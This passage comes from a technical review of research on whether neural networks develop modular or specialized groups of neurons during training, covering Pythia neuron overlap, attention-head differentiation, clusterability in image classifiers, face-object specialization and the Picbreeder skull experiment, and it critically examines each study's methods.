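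In the adjective task, the last token is "bad" in both prompts, so this head start disappears. Pythia's first feed-forward layer works in parallel with its first attention layer, so it receives information only about the current token. For "bad", that information is identical in both prompts, so every neuron in the layer should score exactly zero, and Li and Li found that they did. In the other two tasks, 39% to 45% of the top neurons were in that layer.

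Some of Li and Li's results don't fit this explanation. To try to isolate the cause, they inserted other material between the changing word and the noun. An adjective removed the first layer's contribution, but a random word or a punctuation mark didn't, and they report the contradiction as unsolved. The explanation would cover these results only if the inserted material differed between the two prompts or left the changing word in last place. Checking the prompts should show whether either was the case.

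The top neurons also depend on the answer words, because the gradient depends on which two answers the researcher compares. In artificial versions of the tasks, changing the answer words replaced about 85% of the top neurons, which makes them a poor candidate for a module devoted to grammar.

Li and Li consider it important that different random starting weights gave almost the same amount of overlap. But if the overlap comes from the sentences, any random network should show it, though in different neurons. Other methods call for similar caution. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that features extracted from random transformers can get interpretability scores surprisingly similar to those of features from trained ones. Untrained vision networks also contain selective units. Structure before training can be real and can influence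 later learning, but an untrained model can't do either grammar task, so its neurons can't be divided by the functions they serve in those tasks.

### Two jumps and a changing membership

The overlap between the regular and irregular tasks stayed at 13% to 16% for the first 17 steps of the longer run. It jumped by 6.7 percentage points between steps 18 and 19, fluctuated, and jumped by another 15.4 points between steps 79 and 80. After that, it stayed between 53% and 61%. The other run had similar jumps at steps 23 to 25 and 74 to 75. Both runs used the same text in the same order but jumped at different steps, so it is unlikely that one particular batch of text alone caused each jump.

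A lasting rise is plausible because the tasks require the same skill. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia models begin to prefer correct word forms by about 100 million tokens, and this model had processed about 170 million by step 80. A model that had learned number agreement could use the same neurons for regular and irregular nouns. Such sharing would be evidence that tasks requiring the same narrow skill can come to share neurons very early, but not that a broad partition forms before narrow ones.

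The sharpness of the jumps is less certain. In the longer run, Li and Li alternated between two measurement slots, one for odd steps and one for even steps, so a difference between neighboring steps could come from the change of slot as well as from a change in the network. The overlap was still 53.6% at step 85, an odd step, so the higher level appeared in both slots. Comparing only steps that used the same slot would show how sudden the rise was.

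In the same run, the overlap also dropped by 15.1 points and then rose by 14.9 around steps 114 to 116, and this swing is unexplained. It shows that a one-step change as large as the second jump can occur without leaving a lasting difference. Li and Li put the second jump at 20.4 standard deviations relative to the first 17 steps, when the learning rate was lowest and little was changing. Relative to variation over the whole run, it is 6.2 standard deviations.

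As the overlap grew, the neurons in it kept changing. Over the first 85 steps, 2,303 different neurons were shared at some point, and 1,124 of them entered or left the shared set at least three times. Only 165 were in it at both step 24 and step 80, while the set contained about 527 neurons at step 85. Similarly, in the later stages of training the code model that Wilam studied, neurons repeatedly left and rejoined the sets that handled each piece of grammar.

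This turnover also weakens the idea of a partition set in advance. In the longer run, only 10% to 22% of a grammar task's top neurons at step 85 had been among its top neurons after the first step. Li and Li emphasize that 53% to 64% of the final top neurons had positive scores after the first step, but roughly half of all neurons would by chance. The corresponding figure in the other run was 79%, which is better evidence that early tendencies persist. Two runs are too few to tell which is typical, and they differed in numerical precision and possibly in other settings.

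The physical tasks showed no lasting grouping. Their overlap with each other was almost the same as with tasks from other domains, apart from a brief rise at steps 19 to 23 for the tasks about bouncing and floating. The model hardly improved on the physical or social tasks. Li and Li therefore suggest that groups form only in domains the model is learning, which also fits the results for GPT-2.

They also suggest that physical reasoning needs a larger model, citing second-hand evidence that finished Pythia models lack such groups at 1.4 billion parameters and have them at 2.8 billion. Their own runs can't show this because they stopped after 165 steps, a tiny fraction of normal training. A small model might develop the groups later, and a large one might also lack them that early.

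### Interference or historical accident

Han and colleagues think that neurons in models specialize by domain because this reduces interference. Predicting the end of a detective story can require grammar, deduction, and knowledge of people's motives and of how objects move. If the same neurons handled all of these, their signals could mix, and a training step that improved one ability could damage another. Specialization in the brain might also save energy, but transformers specialize even though training doesn't penalize them for using more neurons. Han and colleagues conclude that specialization doesn't require a need to save energy.

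That conclusion doesn't show that interference caused the separation. All six models learned from large collections of text in which grammar, mathematics and social situations have different statistics, and the separate neurons could reflect those differences. Han and colleagues examined only finished models, so they couldn't see whether the domains interfered with one another before separating.

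Li and Li looked for interference by comparing the gradients of different tasks on the shared neurons. If the gradients point in opposite directions, an update that helps one task harms the other. In one run, agreement between the gradients fell below that of random neurons as the shared set grew, then recovered after some neurons left the set. One would expect this pattern if conflict between tasks caused the neurons to separate. In the other run, the dips were one third to one half as deep, and agreement never fell clearly below the random level.

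Li and Li also argue that interference can't have created the partition because the partition exists before learning. This argument fails if the early overlap only reflects the test sentences, and interference could then still cause the functional partition that training produces. Their main tasks are badly suited to the question, since regular and irregular agreement require almost the same skill and are unlikely to conflict. Language and arithmetic would be a better pair, in a model large enough to learn both.

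They found no sign that the more successful tasks held back learning of the adjective task either. The neurons shared by the regular and irregular tasks received 2.25 to 2.73 times as much gradient as the adjective task's neurons, but the weight updates were about the same size. The optimizer rescales each update by the recent size of its gradient, so a larger gradient doesn't automatically produce a larger change.

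The rival explanation is that the final division is a historical accident, determined by small differences early in training. Chance could decide which neurons do a job or, in a stronger version, which jobs share neurons. There is good evidence for the weaker version. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a small transformer that can continue a repeated pattern using any of three circuits. Which circuit it develops depends on its starting weights, but researchers can't predict the outcome just by checking which circuit starts out largest.

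Evidence from finished models counts against the stronger version, in which chance decides which tasks share neurons. Across the six models that Han and colleagues studied, the same pairs of tasks tended to have high overlap, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between models. If the sharing were due to chance, this correlation should be much lower. But the consistency could come from interference, similar training data or similar prompts, and this result doesn't distinguish among them.

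A better test would train the same model several times from different random weights and follow related and unrelated tasks until the model had learned them. If interference drives the separation, neurons with conflicting gradients should tend to lose one of their functions, and preventing the conflict should reduce the separation. Researchers could prevent the conflict by training a separate copy of the network on each domain's text alone, with every copy starting from the same weights. If the copies still used different neurons for different domains, the data and the starting weights would be enough to explain the separation.

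## How groups of units form over training in other networks

Only a few other studies track how groups of units form during training. Together with the 2023 study of transformers, they show three patterns: grouping can rise early and then level off, links between neurons can spread through the network and then shrink to a smaller core, and groups can appear in the neurons' activity before they appear in the weights. None of the studies shows broad groups splitting into narrower ones, although work on attention heads comes close to addressing whether they do.

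### Neurons shared between classes

If a network goes from broad functions to narrow ones, neurons that serve several classes should gradually give way to neurons that serve only one. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, looked for this change in small, fully connected image classifiers. They saved 20 snapshots of each network. For each class, they selected the 50 neurons with the highest average activity in a layer. They then built a graph of these neurons, linking two neurons more strongly the more often both exceeded their own averages on images of the same class.

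The table shows what happened to the lists in the first layer of a network that classified handwritten digits. The last column gives the values expected if each digit's 50 neurons were drawn at random from the layer's 512.

| | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 20 | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons on only one digit's list | 110 | 156 | 198 |
| Average overlap between two digits' lists | 10.3 | 8.5 | 4.9 |

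The study says its counts of shared neurons include only neurons that belong to exactly two digits, but then the digit 0's list of 50 neurons would have to contain 88. The counts make sense if they also include neurons shared with other digits, so the table lists them as overlaps.

Neurons became more specific to single digits, although two of the ten digits lost a few exclusive neurons. But both rows also moved toward the random values without reaching them. Early in training, the lists overlapped far more than expected by chance, perhaps because some neurons were highly active for almost every digit. The later change could just mean that these neurons became less active relative to the others. Digits that look alike kept most of their shared neurons. The overlap between 4 and 9 went from 28 to 24, and the overlap between 3 and 5 went from 19 to 18.

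Mostafa and Mondal report similar changes for all their datasets. If that includes the two with shuffled labels, on which the networks did little better than guessing, the changes don't require a network to learn the classes. The lists also don't show what happens to individual neurons, or whether removing a digit's neurons would harm recognition of only that digit. The study is therefore weak evidence for the coarse-to-fine claim.

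### Links that spread and then shrink

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, also studied digit classifiers, but linked two neurons whenever the correlation between their activities exceeded a threshold. Neurons became correlated within about 10 training steps. By about step 100, the links had formed one extensive network, which had shrunk to a more compact one by step 200,000. This growth and shrinkage appeared at thresholds from 0.5 to 1.0. Accuracy rose quickly until about step 100 and more slowly afterwards.

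A network with no groups could go through the same stages. In the linear theory, while a network has learned only one distinction, every hidden neuron's activity is a multiple of the same pattern, so every pair of neurons has a correlation of 1 or −1. If it has learned k distinctions equally well and spread them over the neurons at random, the average squared correlation is 1/k. Ten equally different digits allow nine independent distinctions, so the typical size of a correlation would fall from 1 to about 0.33, which is below the lowest threshold in the study.

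This explanation is incomplete because it implies the same result for networks of any size. Liu and Wang found that the links shrank clearly only in smaller networks, while large ones were most connected at the end of training. Late condensation therefore isn't a general feature even of digit classifiers.

They also sorted the neurons by activity and found a pattern for each digit that appeared early and changed little afterwards. This is an early rise followed by a plateau, but it occurs at the level of single digits, the finest categories in the labels.

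### Modularity and accuracy

In *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks*, Gu, Mattar and colleagues (2023) trained 120 copies of a small network to report whether an input matched the one shown five steps earlier. The networks were Hebbian, meaning some connections also changed during the task, depending on which neurons were active together. Every 10 epochs, the researchers correlated the activity of each network's 120 hidden neurons within short time windows and searched the resulting graphs for groups of neurons.

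A faint grouping was visible by epoch 10 and became much clearer over the next several hundred epochs. The number of groups fell during this time, but it should have risen if broad groups had been splitting into finer ones. Neurons also switched groups between time windows more often as training went on.

Part of the rise in modularity (Q) may come from the search for groups. The neurons were highly correlated at first and much less so later, and a search tends to find a higher Q in a graph with fewer links. Each window also contained only 50 time points, so even unrelated neurons would show correlations of about 0.14 by chance. Shuffling each neuron's activity in time and repeating the search would show how much of the final Q could arise by chance.

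Within a single network, modularity and accuracy rose together. Their correlation approached 1 in the middle of training and was still about 0.6 near the end. Across the 120 networks at the same epoch, however, the correlation was positive early on and negative from the middle of training onward.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose one network's Q rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over training as its accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, while another's Q rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as its accuracy rises from 75% to 90%. Modularity and accuracy rise together in each network, but the second network is more modular and less accurate than the first at both points.

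Gu and colleagues suggest that strong modularity could limit how much a network can represent. The negative correlation could also come from differences in how the networks learned, since some made almost no progress for 200 epochs while others improved quickly and then got worse for a time. In either case, a network that becomes more modular as it improves isn't necessarily improving because of its modularity. The same caution applies to Mostafa and Mondal's digit and image classifiers, where modularity often rose with accuracy. In one of their networks, though, the correlation ranged from −0.49 to 0.87 depending on the layer and the measure.

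### Activity before weights

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, compared groups in the activity with groups in the weights. They used recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. In one task, the network had to remember two independent bits, which input pulses switched on or off. The researchers divided the neurons into two equal groups before training and added a penalty for any information the groups shared:

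total loss = task error + a × (sum of squared weights) + b × (mutual information between the groups)

The mutual information is 1 bit if both groups store the same random bit, and zero if they store independent bits. The constants a and b set the strength of the two penalties.

The researchers then calculated Q for the two preset groups from the correlations between neurons (functional modularity) and from the recurrent weights (structural modularity). Functional modularity rose within about 300 training steps, and structural modularity followed more gradually. Their final averages were 0.30 and 0.11, out of a possible 0.5. In a second task, separating two mixed signals, functional modularity again rose first, and the final values were similar to those in the first task.

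Only 10 of the 20 memory networks developed clearly modular weights, and the timing results come from those 10. In one failed run, one group of neurons stopped contributing to the task and carried mostly noise. Because noise shares little information with anything, the network satisfied the penalty without dividing the task between groups.

The training objective also encouraged separation by penalizing shared information. Without that penalty, all 20 networks still learned the memory task, but most neurons responded to both bits and functional modularity was about zero, so the task alone did not lead the networks to form the two groups.

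The order is less surprising given how the two scores work. The penalty acts directly on activity, which gives the activity-based score a head start. The scores can also respond very differently to the same change in weights. Suppose a neuron receives input from 100 others in its group through random weights with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If training raises each weight by 0.1 and all 100 neurons have an activity of 1, the neuron's total input rises by 10. That is as large as the typical total from the random parts, which partly cancel. The neuron would now respond strongly to its group, but the average absolute weight would grow by only about 0.5%, so structural modularity would hardly change.

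The penalty on squared weights may then slowly shrink the random part and expose the pattern. This would fit another result from the second task, where, without the penalty, functional modularity stayed at 0.38 but structural modularity ended at 0.01 instead of 0.09.

Small, coordinated changes in the weights may produce functional groups before the weights look modular. Tomoda and colleagues conclude that functional specialization probably drives the reorganization of the weights, but this reading is less safe because a network can learn to respond differently to the same inputs only if its weights change. Béna and Goodman's networks had modular wiring but little specialization, so neither structural nor functional modularity guarantees the other.

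### Attention heads that start out alike

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads, which work in parallel and draw information from earlier tokens in different ways. The architecture fixes which weights belong to each head, as it does for built-in experts, so training can change only the heads' roles.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* describes the stages of its training. The model first learns which token tends to follow which, then longer common sequences. Next, it develops heads that attend to the previous token, and finally induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. For example, if "Harry Potter" has appeared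 once, an induction head helps predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

The refined local learning coefficient roughly measures how many directions in a head's weights matter to the model. The researchers estimated it by making random changes to one head at a time:

coefficient ≈ nβ × (average loss after the changes − loss before)

Here n is the number of samples, and β sets how strongly the procedure favors changes that keep the loss low. In theory, each direction in which the loss rises like a parabola adds one half to the coefficient, and a direction that leaves the loss unchanged adds nothing. If the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, the coefficient is one half, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss. Second-layer heads that had memorized many sequences tended to have higher coefficients than those that followed a simple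 rule.

The 16 heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. When the researchers clustered the curves, the clusters matched the types of head they had identified from behavior. In the second layer, using two clusters separated the two induction heads from the other six. With four clusters, the six split into pairs, one of which specialized in matching brackets. With still more clusters, the two induction heads also separated from each other.

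The apparent order in which broad types split into finer ones reflects the number of clusters the researchers requested. They clustered whole curves, from the beginning of training to the end, so two heads that separate early but stay close can share a cluster, while two that separate late and end far apart do not. Dating a split would require finding the first step at which two curves differ by more than repeated estimates of the same curve do.

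Ablations give more direct evidence about roles. At step 8,500 of about 50,000, several heads that ended up as previous-token, current-token or induction heads were still helping to predict simple common sequences. One first-layer head was important for one set of sequences at that step and for matching brackets by the end of training. The heads therefore began with similar roles and moved to different ones, but there is no demonstrated stage in between when they formed a few broad types.

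The two induction heads had almost equal coefficients on ordinary text by the end of training, but one mattered more for computer code. They also began to use earlier context at different times, so they may have differed from the moment they formed. Clusters fitted to this run mostly carried over to three others, although two of the four runs developed only one induction head. The number of heads may also matter. In a simplified mathematical model, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that when there are more heads, some move further from the average direction.

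*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with such curves. The study followed the 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers of Pythia-1B over 154 checkpoints. The standard procedure for estimating the coefficient changed the model's weights by several times their usual size and altered its predictions, so the estimates describe more than the immediate surroundings of the trained weights.

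They also measured how steeply the loss rises around each component's weights. Curves for different components had a median rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.47 for the effects of removing the components. Most of the change in each curve therefore followed a trend shared across the model, and only departures from that trend could reveal a component's own role. A related measure, which counts the directions that the loss constrains, was more specific to each component.

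Measuring heads one at a time can also miss a function they perform together. On a bracket-matching task, Ji and colleagues found that removing all eight first-layer heads at once had a far larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

### Heads and the tokens they help to predict

Susceptibility is a newer measure of how each head affects the prediction of particular tokens. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) made small random changes to one head and checked whether the changes that raised the model's overall loss also raised its loss on a given token. If so, the head was helping to predict that token, but if those changes tended to lower the token's loss, the head was suppressing it.

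By the end of training, the heads in the two-layer model mostly acted together. A single pattern, in which the heads collectively support or suppress a token, accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The heads involved in induction differed from the rest only in the next pattern, which accounted for 1.8% and 0.4%. By this measure the division among heads is weak, though Lampinen and colleagues showed that features with little variance can still be important to a network.

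In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement at four checkpoints. They mapped the tokens at each checkpoint, placing tokens close together if the heads had similar effects on them.

| Training step | Arrangement of tokens on the map |
|---|---|
| 900 | Little sorting by kind |
| 9,000 | A separate cluster for runs of spaces, with most other kinds still mixed |
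| 17,500 | Distinct regions for kinds such as word endings and repeated sequences |
| 49,900 | Similar regions, with the runs of spaces joined to the main body at both ends |

Runs of spaces, a narrow category, stood apart on the map at step 9,000, before word starts had separated from word endings, so the order doesn't fit a simple progression from broad to narrow. The averages for those two broad kinds had begun to move apart by then, however. Spaces may have separated early because they are very common in the training text, especially in code.

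The map groups tokens, so it shows only indirectly how the heads divide their work, and it can distort large distances. The researchers found finer subdivisions, such as function words among the word endings, but they describe these only for the finished model.

Four runs from different random starting weights produced similar maps, although the heads that did each job differed between runs. The data and architecture seem to determine which functions form, while chance influences which heads perform them.

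*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) finds responses to hundreds of patterns in the fully trained language model Pythia-14M, far more than the eight kinds of token in the earlier maps. Applying the same method to the model's training checkpoints could show whether these patterns grow out of a few larger ones. If they do, the number of clusters should rise during training, and most new clusters should consist of tokens that were previously in the same cluster.

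### Selectivity before training

Baek and colleagues reported in 2021 that vision networks with random weights already contain units that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects.

Information can also be easy to read from an untrained network even when no unit is dedicated to it. Ji and colleagues fitted linear predictors to the activity in Pythia-1B. In the untrained network, these predictors recovered how deeply brackets were nested with a score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and a random mixture of information from earlier tokens is likely to preserve such counts. The score for the distance back to the last unmatched bracket, which depends on the order of the brackets, rose from 0.03 to 0.68 over training.

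This early structure is not yet a functional partition, and neither are the neurons that related tasks share in Pythia at step zero. To test whether the early structure influences the functions units later serve, researchers could follow the face-selective units through training and compare how many stay selective with how many randomly chosen units become selective.

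## Whether finished networks are modular without being made so

An early partition would matter most if it left the network modular after ordinary training. The weights of finished networks tend to be slightly more clustered than chance would produce, and many networks contain parts that specialize in one job. There is much less evidence that networks divide into a few broad groups that work almost independently. The best examples are vision networks trained on both faces and objects, and the large language models in which Han and colleagues found different neurons for different domains.

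### Clusters in the weights

Filan and colleagues looked for modules in image classifiers by treating each network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as connection strengths. In convolutional networks, each node was a channel, a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image. Spectral clustering gave each node 12 coordinates, chosen so that strongly connected nodes lie close together, and then sorted the nodes into 12 groups by position. The researchers compared each network's normalized cut, which is lower in more clusterable networks, with those of 50 shuffled copies, or 100 for the ImageNet networks.

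| Network | Before training | After training | Weights shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10.2 to 10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Fully connected, digits, dropout and pruning | 10.2 to 10.4 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.45 to 8.63 | 8.84 | 8.28 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 8.45 to 8.63 | 6.34 | 7.98 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Not reported | 4.13 | 4.19 |

Fully connected networks usually became more clusterable during training. Those trained without a penalty on large weights were also more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled copies. But the clusters are far from independent. A cut of 8.35 across 12 clusters means that about 70% of a typical cluster's connection weight leads outside it, compared with about 92% for equal groups chosen at random.

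An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic" in absolute terms. It divided each network into four groups of neurons and compared its clusterability with that of 320 shuffled copies. Of ten pruned networks trained on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10, five were less clusterable than all their shuffled copies, and only one was more clusterable than all of them. With dropout, nine out of ten were more clusterable than all their copies.

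The result also depends on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues repeated the test on pruned, fully connected networks with 4, 7 or 10 groups, most networks had a lower cut than all 320 shuffled copies, but with two groups, none of the 40 networks did. For networks trained on digits without dropout, the two-group cut was 0.333 after training and 0.330 after shuffling. If all connections were equally strong, separating the input and first hidden layer from the later layers would give 0.337. The best two-way division in these networks is therefore probably between early and late layers, which doesn't show whether units within a layer split by function.

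Depth can also make a large network look modular. If a chain of 48 equal layers were split into 12 groups of four consecutive whole layers, only about 23% of a typical group's connection weight would cross its border. Filan and colleagues found a figure of 24% for Inception-V3, a deep ImageNet classifier, and it hardly changed when they shuffled the weights within layers. They attribute the low figure to the network's branching design, but its depth may also contribute.

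All six ImageNet networks in the study were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. This is strong evidence that training arranged the weights nonrandomly, but the effect was small. The cut was about 1% below the shuffled average for Inception-V3 and ResNet-50, and 7% below for ResNet-18, the largest difference.

Filan and colleagues conclude that training did not increase clusterability in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 without pruning, though their averages are less uniform than this suggests. One version, trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, had a cut of 5.29, well below the range before training. Its shuffled copies averaged an even lower 2.07, so the low cut came from the sizes of the weights and not from how training had arranged them. A very low cut can also arise when a few neurons are almost disconnected from the rest, which the researchers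 saw in some of their fully connected networks.

### What the clusters owe to learning

Clusters could be a side effect of changing the weights many times. To check this, Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks learned nothing, and their cuts stayed in the range seen before training, even after 1,000 epochs. Pruning lowered the cuts, but no further than in shuffled copies.

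The researchers then reduced the set to 3,000 random images, few enough for a network without dropout to memorize. All ten such networks learned every label. After pruning, they were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. Their average cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for the copies. Networks trained on real pictures of clothing had almost the same figures, 8.69 and 9.03.

Clusterability therefore rises in networks that learn and not in those that don't. The experiment compares outcomes, so it doesn't show when clusters form during training. It also weakens the case that clusters correspond to broad functions. Memorizing random labels produced about as much clustering as learning to recognize clothes, even though random labels have no broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, to separate.

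A second experiment built clusters into the initial weights. The researchers randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and all other weights between hidden neurons by 0.6. This kept the average size of the weights the same but raised the share of connection weight within tags from 10% to 46%. After ordinary training on digits and then pruning, the average cut was 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks with standard initial weights, and accuracy was still about 98%. In convolutional networks, this had little effect.

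A division present at the start can evidently leave a trace in the finished weights even if the task doesn't require it. The cut doesn't show whether the tagged groups went on to do different jobs. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests this for clusters found in ordinary networks by disabling each cluster, generating images that excite it, and comparing the results with those for random groups of neurons. It finds evidence of specialization in a range of networks, but a cluster can be more specialized than a random group and still be far from independent.

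### Separate weights for separate jobs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started with functions and looked for the weights that perform them. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The mask had to preserve performance on one sub-task while removing as many weights as possible, and the remaining weights were the candidate module.

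One network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations and an extra input to choose between them. Although nothing encouraged the network to specialize, addition and multiplication shared few weights in the hidden layers and more in the first and last layers.

Other networks had to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d. Each learned two adders with few weights in common, although it could have used one adder twice. When Csordás and colleagues removed all the weights that the first sum needed, a recurrent network's accuracy fell to 2% on that sum and stayed at 100% on the other. In a feed-forward network, the figures were 20% and 94%.

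Removing weights in this way is an important check because learning a mask is a form of training. A search through millions of possible masks might assemble a working subnetwork that the full network never uses. Deleting such a subnetwork should do little harm. In this case, the deletion did severe damage, but only to the corresponding sum.

Csordás and colleagues also found little reuse outside arithmetic. They trained a network on a series of digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The network could have learned a new first layer to unscramble the pixels and reused its existing weights for the rest, but it mostly used fresh weights for each task until few were left. The researchers suggest that standard networks have difficulty routing information to an existing module because the weights that carry the information also transform it. To reuse an adder, a network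 must deliver the second pair of numbers in the same format as the first.

In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the masks identified weights that the network needed for only one class. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to mistake airplanes for birds or ships, which often also have a blue background. This specialization is at the level of single classes, and it could exist whether or not the network also had broad groups for animals and vehicles.

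### A split between faces and objects

The best example of a broad division in vision comes from Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. They asked why the human brain has regions devoted to faces. Networks trained only to recognize objects did badly on faces, as did networks trained only on faces when tested on objects. Networks trained on both tasks did well by developing largely separate systems for faces and objects.

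According to an MIT News article, *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the network's early stages of processing were general and its final stages depended on components dedicated to faces. Nothing in the architecture reserved units for faces. The shift from general to specialized processing resembles a coarse-to-fine order across the network's layers, but it doesn't show that the division arose early in training.

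Separation also depended on the tasks. In a talk listed on the seminar site World Wide, the researchers reported that networks trained on objects and either food or cars separated the two tasks less than networks trained on objects and faces. So a network doesn't automatically form a new pathway for each task. Telling faces apart may need unusual features that are of little use for telling a chair from a dog.

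Neurons that respond selectively to faces would alone be weak evidence for a face-specific pathway, because Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) found them even in untrained networks, in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*. The neurons also have to matter much more for recognizing faces than for other tasks.

### What goes in and what comes out

Grouping neurons by the inputs they respond to can give different groups from grouping them by their effects on the output. If two neurons both respond to furry animals, but one raises the score for "dog" and the other raises the score for "cat", they belong together by input but not by effect. If one neuron responds to dogs facing left and another to dogs facing right, but both raise the score for "dog", they belong together by effect but not by input.

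Lange and colleagues found the mismatch between these two kinds of grouping in 249 trained digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They used four similarity measures, two based on inputs and two on effects, each in a raw and a normalized version, and searched for the grouping with the highest Q under each.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among the effect-based measures was already present in these networks, so it can't be evidence of learned modules. The input-based measures agreed with one another only after training. Training also brought the two families of measures slightly closer, but they remained far apart.

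Lange and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that dropout raised Q more than any other setting they tried. It hardly changed the number of groups, but it made units within a group near-copies of one another, perhaps so that the network could still work when dropout switched one of them off. This may also explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. Such copies give a high Q even if the network has not divided its task into parts.

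Lange and colleagues are also unsure that Q suits this purpose. Its chance term assumes that links form at random, but neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so some similarity between them is expected. It isn't clear how much similarity should count as more than chance.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to the idea that good performance brings good internal structure. Its fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training toward a fixed objective tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should vary independently affect one another.

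The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small neural network draws each picture. It receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. Because position is essentially the network's only input, any hidden neuron's activity across all positions can also be drawn as a picture.

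One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered network, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The original and retrained networks produce pictures that look identical, but their hidden neurons are very different.

In the original network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained copy, the hidden neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides don't become symmetrical until the output. Changing one weight usually distorts the skull without any recognizable meaning.

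The copy is unlikely to contain the same structure in a simply rotated form. The linear theory gives a reason to expect a rotation, since random starting weights spread each distinction over many neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked along the directions in which the activity varied most, and also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on a choice of axes. Only the original changed in meaningful ways, though they tried only a few of the possible directions.

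The history of the two networks is relevant to the coarse-to-fine claim. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors between generations 20 and 36, followed by something like a face and then the skull itself. Each new picture inherited the regularities of the previous one. Gradient descent went more directly to the finished picture, without first building in symmetry. Kumar and colleagues argue that the order of learning determines the final representation, and that if a network learns the two sides of the picture separately, they may be hard to unify afterwards.

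The comparison can't isolate the effect of order, because Picbreeder differed from gradient descent in almost everything else. Its networks started small and grew, and people chose which ones to keep, often favoring symmetrical pictures. Woolley and Stanley had also found earlier that when networks were evolved toward a fixed Picbreeder image, without people guiding the search, they were more bloated than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target is part of the cause and that gradient descent may not be responsible.

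The skull result is also weak evidence about language models. The copied network trained on every pixel of one image, so it never had to handle anything new. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might benefit much more from learning symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data could unify a fractured representation. They also cite failures of language models, such as GPT-3 correctly adding up pencils, pens and erasers but miscounting chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake, and a wrong answer can't show whether a model has two mechanisms for adding or one unreliable one.

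### Replies to the skull experiment

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that wiring explains part of the difference. When they kept the Picbreeder network's sparse connections and trained new weights, some hidden neurons developed symmetrical patterns. They then tried to find good wiring automatically by removing neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and retraining the rest. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its hidden patterns more regular.

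To score the results, they slightly changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the intended object. The score is the share of weights for which it did.

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned by three standard methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pruned by similarity, best version | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Picbreeder original | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

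Gradient descent can thus reach a somewhat better structure, but the result was still well short of the originals. The score is also imperfect evidence of modularity, because a weight that does nothing passes the test. It measures how well a picture survives small changes, and while modular networks may do better on this, so can redundant ones.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They added a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity, and rewarded the first network when that activity was easy to reconstruct. On the butterfly, this made the hidden patterns visibly more regular.

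The same method sped up grokking, the delayed move from memorizing examples to solving new ones. On division modulo 97, a transformer with the extra objective needed about one-twelfth as many training steps as one with weight decay alone. This suggests that regular representations can help a network generalize sooner. It doesn't show that networks become modular on their own, because the added objective pushed the network toward regularity, and regular activity doesn't have to come from separate modules.

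### How shared neurons can hide separate mechanisms

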